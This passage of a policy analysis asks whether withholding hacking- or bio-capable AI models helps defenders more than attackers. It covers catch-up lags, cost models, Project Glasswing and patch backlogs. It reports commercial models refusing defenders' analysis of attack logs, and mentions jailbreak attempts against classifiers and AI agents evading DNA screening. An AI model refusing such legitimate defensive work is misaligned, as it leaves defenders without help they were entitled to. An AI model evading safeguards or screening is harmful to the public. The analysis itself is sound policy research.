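| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | Up to 7 months | Steps completed in a long attack |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking ability, in a combined score from many tests |

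The two organisations' figures moved in opposite directions. Epoch's figure for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's figure for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then fell. AISI trusts its result on short tasks more than its result on simulated networks, because it has only a few networks to test on.

All these figures measure how long others took to match earlier models. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long others will take to match that model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and points out that it is an uncertain forecast. It equals the backward-looking gap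 only if progress is steady.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps in April 2026, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test of building exploits.

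Together, these measurements give a rough forecast. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead widens this to between 7 and 20 months. The forecast assumes that progress continues at its old pace. AISI found in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and it could not tell whether the two April models marked the start of a faster trend. If they did, open-weight models could catch up sooner.

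A weaker model may be good enough well before then. Epoch's October list also includes an experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed the model where to look, as Fort had done with his, but real attackers can read them too.

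Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### The falling cost of a copy

Some actors have to wait because they can't afford to train an equivalent model, even if they know how. For them, the lag depends on how quickly the cost falls. Suppose that the first developer spends C0 on a system, and that the cost of reaching the same ability falls by a factor of r every year. After t years, a copy costs

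C(t) = C0 / r^t

If the cost of building a system starts at C0 and falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a budget B after ln(C0/B) / ln(r) years. A system that first cost $1 billion would be affordable to a group with $10 million after 4.2 years if r is 3, 2.6 years if r is 6, and 1.7 years if r is 16.

The lowest of these values comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how much computing power language models built between 2012 and 2023 needed to predict text equally well. The requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months, which gives an r between 1.8 and 5.3. Analysts who compare recent models by their scores on collections of tests get larger values. Values of 6 and 16 lie within the range of these estimates, and one informal calculation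 gives 60.

The estimates differ partly because they track different abilities. A little extra training can greatly improve a model's test scores while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. The estimates also count different costs, and most include only the computing power for the final training run, leaving out staff, failed experiments, and the cost of using the model afterwards. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Their training then looks cheap for what they can do, but each answer costs more to produce.

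Distillation further complicates the comparison, because estimates based on distilled models include what their makers saved by copying other models. If only the withheld model has the dangerous ability, outsiders have no model to copy it from, so the lower values of r are safer to use.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 can be compared over a longer period. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672. The Brown students' run would have cost $50,000 five years earlier, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The comparison is loose, since both figures depend on the price of rented chips and Karpathy used far newer ones. But it suggests that costs do not always fall at the fastest rates analysts have found.

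The formula does not cover rivals that already have the money. A company that can spend $1 billion today can begin at once, so its lag depends on how long it takes to work out the method and train the model. The falling cost mainly determines when smaller companies, universities and eventually criminal groups can follow.

### Slow cases and fast ones

Others have taken from weeks to years to match a system. The table measures this lag from the first system's announcement, or from its discovery if the discoverers kept it secret.

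| First system | Next system | Lag | What the second group could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years | Nothing from GCHQ |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Use of GPT-4, but little about its method |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | A paper, smaller versions, and Grover's code |
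| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | A detailed paper and limited use |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months, not a full match | Use of o1-preview, with its reasoning hidden |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days, not a full match | OpenAI's own parallel work |

The slowest case comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970, James Ellis, a GCHQ mathematician, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found two different practical methods, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret until 1997.

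Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea in 1976 in *New Directions in Cryptography*, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a method much like Cocks's. There is no evidence that any of them had help from GCHQ. The agency kept its secret for 27 years, but for the last 21 of them others could use the idea anyway. The lag was probably as long as six years because few people outside governments worked on cryptography then, and nobody outside them knew the problem had a solution.

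Once everyone knows that nuclear bombs work, a country may be able to design one from public sources. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test this. It gave the task to two young physicists with no weapons experience, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. When the physicists needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts estimated the result. By 1967, the physicists had designed a plutonium bomb. Dobson later recalled that officials told him it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

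By the 1960s, secrecy about the basic design was therefore no longer much of an obstacle. The physicists had a little help that a real country would lack, since they could use experts' estimates instead of running experiments. They also had only a design on paper, not the plutonium or hands-on skill to build it. Those were harder to get, which helps explain why few countries had the bomb decades after its basic physics became public.

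Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 to predict the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them. They published the method in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and the weights, and offered limited use through a website. In September a startup, Chai Discovery, introduced Chai-1, which the company said solved 77% of a standard set of problems about how drugs attach to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November DeepMind released its code and let academics apply for the weights. That same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies could also use.

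The language models in the table come from a comparison based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 but only four months to produce a capable rival to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering. SemiAnalysis also finds, in its own set of tests, that open models took half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. A few generations are too few to establish a general rule, and a model can match an older one on tests and still do worse at other work.

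### What lengthens the lag

Scarce chips are the best-supported cause of a long lag, since a group that knows the method still needs chips to train the model. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with fewer chips is limited to smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so it also learns the method more slowly. But chip scarcity matters less as training costs fall. If costs fall by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same system after 2.1 years. At r = 16, it could do so after 10 months.

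Keeping the training method secret can also delay rivals, though how long depends on the ability. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, open-weight models will probably stay close behind in coding, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. Much of hacking has the same features. A developer that hides how it trained a hacking model may therefore gain little time, since a rival can let its own model practise on old software flaws and reward every successful attack. Secrecy should delay rivals longer when a model can learn the ability only from rare data or slow laboratory experiments.

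The number of rivals matters because withholding a model delays the capability only until the first rival releases an equivalent. Suppose a single rival would take two years on average to build and release one, and its chance of success is the same at every moment. With five such rivals working independently, the average wait for the first release is a fifth as long, or about five months. In practice, rivals use similar methods and run into similar obstacles, so adding more of them shortens the wait by less than this. If four of the five also agreed to withhold the model, the average wait would go back to two years.

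## Whether the delay falls on attackers or defenders

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. Whether the delay reduces harm depends on how much each side would have gained from the model and how soon each could get an equivalent elsewhere.

### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether publishing research, including trained models, helps attackers or defenders more. It covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or the wider benefits of open science.

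Publication helps an attacker little if he would have discovered the information himself or got it from another attacker. He must also be able to use what he reads. He needs almost nothing more to use a finished program for breaking into a particular system, but he needs a factory to use a paper on enriching uranium.

Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. Researchers built both Grover, one of the text generators that followed GPT-2, and a detector for machine-written articles. Articles that had slipped past the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the researchers retrained it on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to choose which articles to send out.

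How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It helps them only if it leads more people to work on a defence, a good defence is possible, and they can afford to spread it to everyone at risk. A warning is most valuable when attackers could misuse a technology in many ways that aren't obvious. If there is only one obvious way to misuse it, defenders probably know about it already.

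People gain most from a published result when they are capable enough to use it but not capable enough to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Who benefits from a release depends on what the developer releases. A new idea helps a strong laboratory that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong laboratory could write it from the published paper. Weights help people who can run a model but can't afford to train it. A developer that publishes its method and withholds only the weights therefore delays mainly people without the money or skill for a training run.

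### Patches, locks and viruses

A software company can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers may find the flaw without help, because software has many flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing a flaw often favours defenders, at least once the company has had time to prepare a patch.

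Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to that building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every building that had a master key with locks that had none.

For some viruses, there may be no defense to distribute. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, for example, so instructions for making a virus of that sort would help an attacker far more than a doctor. Nuclear weapons are similar, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

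Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was usually harder to defend against than a software flaw because it often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate the head of a company by phone. People could protect themselves by no longer trusting voices, but they would lose a useful way of recognising each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

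Hacking models such as Claude Mythos Preview are partly an exception, because developers can patch the flaws these models find. But unlike the publication of a single flaw, a model can give programmers thousands of flaws to repair. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 without an independent check, so those may include false alarms. Still, repairs were clearly lagging. According to Techzine, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some of the volunteers and staff who maintain the software had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

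### Commey's model of unequal delay

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint, puts the question of who would get the capability anyway into mathematical form. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain substitutes at the rate λS. Defenders obtain them at the rate λD. If a group's rate λ stays constant, the chance that one of its members has a substitute after t years is

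1 − exp(−λt)

A rate of 0.95 per year therefore gives a 61% chance in the first year. The chance is lower than 95% because the rate applies at each moment only to those who still have no substitute.

Immediate release gives the capability to everyone, but it adds nothing for those who would have had a substitute by then. If q is the capability's usefulness to an actor, release adds on average

q·exp(−λt)

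to what that actor can do at time t. The table applies the formulas to Commey's baseline rates after one year, with the capability equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Low-skilled attackers | About 0 | Very long | Almost none | About 1 |

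After a capability has been withheld for a year, a larger share of sophisticated attackers than of defenders has found a substitute, so releasing it would help defenders more.

Commey also adds up each group's use over all future years, giving later years less weight. At his discount rate ρ of 0.35 per year, use a year from now counts about 70% as much as use today. An actor with the model from the start gets 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years of use. Under withholding, the actor gets λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), so the loss is

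1 / (λ + ρ)

This comes to 0.77 discounted years for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. The group with the lower rate always loses more, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers longer discounted use than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

The comparison can change if the capability is more useful to one side. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. At these values, releasing the capability at any point in the first seven months helps the attackers more, and releasing it later helps defenders more.

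The assumption of constant rates also matters. If the most likely substitute for both attackers and defenders is an open-weight model that a competitor will publish in a year, both sides would get it on the same day, and withholding would delay them about equally.

### Low-skilled attackers and irreversible release

Even if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, release may still be a mistake. Low-skilled attackers can't steal weights or train a model, so release gives them nearly the full capability.

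A small amount of such misuse is enough to reverse the comparison. In the table, release gives defenders 0.11 more units of capability than it gives sophisticated attackers. Suppose a unit prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated attackers have it. Release then does more harm than good at the one-year mark if a unit causes more than about 11% as much harm with low-skilled attackers as with sophisticated ones.

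Commey also counts the fact that nobody can recall published weights as a one-time cost of release, on top of ordinary misuse.

He then holds everything else fixed and asks how quickly sophisticated attackers would have to find substitutes before broad release became better than controlled access. The faster they find them, the less harm controlled access prevents, while its disadvantages for defenders and other users remain. In some cases there is therefore a single speed below which controlled access is better and above which broad release is better.

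In other cases there is no threshold, because the better policy does not depend on whether or when sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access is better if low-skilled misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, and release is better if the benefits of access are large enough.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, such as the two rates and the amount of low-skilled misuse. Open weights with safeguards against misuse were best in 43.6% of the combinations. A defender-first window followed by public release was best in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

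These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights were best in 33.4%. Commey says that his baseline values are illustrative and that nobody has measured the real rates.

Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations where sophisticated attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% of those where they found them fastest. The results varied more with the level of low-skilled misuse. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. Within these ranges, a developer would learn more from an estimate of how many new attackers release would create than from a better estimate of how fast a foreign intelligence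 agency could catch up.

### What changes under full non-release

The most restrictive of Commey's four policies is controlled access, a form of structured access for approved users. Full non-release, which is not one of the four, denies the model to these users too, many of whom may be defenders.

Withholding the model also closes some of the attackers' routes, since they can no longer distil it or use it through a false account. To illustrate how the two effects might compare, suppose competitors' releases contribute 0.50 to each group's rate. Sophisticated attackers get another 0.20 from theft and 0.25 from distillation and false accounts, while defenders get another 0.20 from the developer's own service. This invented breakdown adds up to Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders.

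Full non-release would cut the attackers' rate to 0.70 and the defenders' to 0.50. The attackers' average wait would grow by about four and a half months and the defenders' by about seven. After a year, 50% of the attackers and 39% of the defenders would have a substitute. The attackers would stay ahead because they could still steal the weights.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders over software flaws, in which the developer decides when each side gets a new AI model. The developer can also withhold it from both, in which case they continue with the previous one. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it.

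A better model can help the attacker more than the defender when both sides have it, because the defender has more steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chance of success at each step. Their estimates imply that with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview in their series, an attacker has a working exploit after about 12 weeks on average and a defender sends out a patch after about 13. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the averages fall to 7 and 10 weeks. The attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks.

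In the model, full non-release does somewhat better than immediate release to everyone, but worse than giving defenders a head start. The estimates came from five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, and nobody has checked them against real attacks. More importantly, the model assumes that attackers cannot get an equivalent capability from a competing developer.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, provides some direct evidence of what defenders would lose. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese ones, which Anthropic bars from its models. According to a summary in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than this comparison would predict, but only about 40% more when compared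 with 26 large companies from outside China. Losing even the smaller increase would be substantial, but it counts disclosed flaws, and users are safer only once someone has patched them. Anthropic also chose the companies, which may be unusually good at using such a model.

Hosted access can also fail defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack. As Commey recounts, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Defenders without access to a withheld system would similarly have to rely on open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

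### A hacking capability

For hacking, sophisticated attackers probably already have good substitutes for restricted models. The testing company Vals recently compared models on two simulated company networks. Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder simulation, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21.

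*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that in this situation restrictions fall mainly on defenders. Saxe writes that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, and that they avoid closed models because the companies behind them watch for abuse. He therefore wants hacking abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring, and wants American companies to release open weights more aggressively.

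Saxe's claim that skilled attackers can already break in wherever they like is a good reason to expect little benefit from delaying them. But if he is right, the attackers who gain most from release are probably the less skilled ones, who can't yet do this. This objection weakens his case for open weights more than his case for closed models, because a company can refuse or cut off customers who misuse its service.

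Researchers also disagree about whether AI favours attackers in general. An attacker needs only one way in and can easily retry a failed attack, while a defender has to keep systems such as a hospital's computers running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this by setting AI agents against each other in hacking contests where each side attacked and defended. When the defending agents had to keep their systems available, the success rates of defence and attack did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This counts against a large built-in advantage for attackers, but the contests left out the weeks that real organisations spend testing and installing patches.

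The shortage of people to write those patches has become more visible since then. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Lambert sees it as the moment when AI's hacking risks began to materialise. He also cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, though he thinks this looks like the system working.

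The best argument for withholding a hacking model is that it keeps low-skilled attackers from using it. Controlled access also prevents most of this misuse. Commey assumes that it leaves only 4% of the low-skilled misuse that an open release without safeguards would allow. If that is roughly right, withholding the model entirely would prevent only the remaining 4% and whatever attackers could gain through distillation or false accounts, while defenders couldn't use the model at all. For hacking, that looks like a bad trade unless the developer can't keep attackers out of its hosted service.

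### A biological capability

The case for withholding is stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Developing a vaccine takes much longer than patching most software, and public health services then have to get it to millions of people.

Attackers may also have fewer good substitutes. A government laboratory or a vaccine company would plausibly find an equivalent sooner than a terrorist group, though nobody has measured either rate. One of Commey's examples, which is not specifically about biology, assumes that sophisticated attackers wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months. Release then adds 0.82 to the attackers' capability after a year, about 3.7 times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders'.

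How much the model would help an attacker depends on his other skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. In another study, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The difference suggests that handling cells and fluids in a laboratory is still a serious obstacle. Newer models might help more, and according to a later analysis, researchers have overstated the obstacle.

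Release may therefore not give a low-skilled attacker in biology the full capability that Commey's model assumes. The Goldilocks zone is probably at a higher skill level, among people with some training. Chan and colleagues expect people with a basic university education in biology to gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can combine their members' skills and equipment. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

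Withholding can't remove tools that are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 advanced biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A developer therefore gains little by withholding a model that only does what these tools do, and more by withholding one that helps with steps they don't cover, such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

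Full non-release also hurts defenders in biology. To turn a computer design into a living virus, an attacker usually needs someone to make the DNA. DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and an AI system can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar. In one set of tests, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading this screening.

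The people who improve the screening need such designs to test it. There are far fewer of these people than programmers who maintain the world's software, so a developer could give them supervised access to a biological model while withholding it from everyone else.

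## What defenders can do with the time gained

Withholding a dangerous system only delays attacks unless someone strengthens defenses before attackers get an equivalent. If the danger is hacking, programmers can fix software flaws, and companies can install the fixes, replace old equipment and get better at detecting break-ins. If the danger is biological, DNA suppliers can improve their screening, and health services can develop vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Governments can require these steps by law. Nearly all of this depends on a public warning, since few people prepare for a capability they haven't heard of.

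### Time to adapt

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this preparation should be the purpose of any delay. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them, but she rejects lasting restrictions on access as the remedy.

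Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls over time, and a terrorist needs only a fixed level, such as enough to break into a power grid. She writes that a task often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip within a couple of years. A government can still follow the most advanced systems by watching the largest computing centres, because the best model of the day costs more to train every year.

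She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls were easier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that they could rely on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

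Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to help critical infrastructure operators rework their security and build the best models into defensive software. Her biological examples include a universal flu vaccine and stockpiles of protective equipment. Much of her list does not involve AI, and she offers it only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a similar case earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, defining adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

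The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. A developer can therefore lengthen the buffer by holding a model back, or by testing its models and publishing what they are close to being able to do. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

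Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or infrastructure operators could prove too slow. A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She does not extend the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. Her disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors depends partly on how much harm an incomplete defence would let through. A defence that stops most attacks is worth a lot against ordinary hacking, but a single failure to stop an engineered pandemic could be catastrophic.

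### The chance of finishing in time

Commey gives a formula for whether a defender-first window is long enough. The window succeeds if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy and τ the length of the window in years, with λS again the substitution rate of sophisticated attackers. If the rates are constant and the two sides work independently, the chance of success is

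μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If attackers need four months on average (λS = 3), defenders need six (μ = 2), and the window lasts two months, the chance of success is 0.40 × 0.57, or about 23%. The chance that attackers finish first is 34%, and the chance that the window closes before either side finishes is 43%. At these rates, a longer window cannot raise the chance of success above 40%.

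| Assumptions | Two-month window | Six-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers four months, defenders six | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| Attackers four months, defenders three | 39% | 55% | 57% |
| Attackers eight months, defenders six | 25% | 47% | 57% |

In a two-month window, slowing attackers hardly helps, because defenders still usually run out of time. Making defenders twice as fast helps much more. In Commey's example of a window that achieves little, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so even a full year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time. He therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, rather than a date.

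The formula treats deployment as a single event, but securing the world's software takes many thousands of separate repairs. If every defender works at the same rate, the 23% better describes the share of systems that defenders can expect to protect in time. The formula also assigns no value to late protection, although a company that installs a patch in the seventh month is safer from then on. It leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the chosen defenders, both of which would lower the 23%.

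### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a period of early access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Logan Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release. It had been testing the model internally and with a very small outside group, and chose the restricted launch after hearing their feedback.

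By then the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos. They were to search their own products and open-source software for weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Mint, an Indian newspaper, called the head start sensible but noted that participants would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Anthropic's Opus model.

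On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. It also acknowledged that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

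One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The release came nine weeks after the April announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and pass those related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bounty programme failed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works against the safeguards in general. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

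If the classifiers hold, the June release gave the public most of the model's abilities without the dangerous hacking skills, so defenders still had time to prepare for those skills after the release. A US export control directive then interrupted access to both models until the end of June. On 6 October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

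### Flaws found and flaws patched

Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Most partners' results are public only as totals, so outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have repaired.

More detail is available about open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. The table shows Anthropic's figures from May and its latest, from November. One of the May counts comes from a copy that a developer posted to a security mailing list. The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

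| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Much of the time went into checking which of the possible flaws were real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose flaws, and that it has not had the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real.

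The next delay was with the maintainers, who had replied to 3,635 of the reports. Between May and November they patched about three flaws a day, while about 21 new ones were reported each day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no new reports. The two-week average for serious flaws includes only those already patched, so it can make progress look faster than it is.

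Companies repairing their own code were much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing software, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic explains that companies could change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to repair. Still, the comparison suggests that many defenders needed staff and time more than a stronger model.

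*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a less favourable count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. The gap between 217 and 629 probably arises because the ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

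VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The confirmation rate can still be high because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take the company's data on trust.

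Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck linked to Anthropic. This could mean that maintainers fixed the important flaws in time, or that attackers had little use for most of them.

A patch protects people only after they install it, and installing patches in a hurry has its own risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. A series of outages in November, at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggested that rushed patches were breaking systems.

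### Chosen partners and everyone else

A defender-first window protects the organisations a developer chooses while the rest wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By June, just over 200 companies and governments had it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Security companies that Anthropic leaves out may also lose customers to those it admits.

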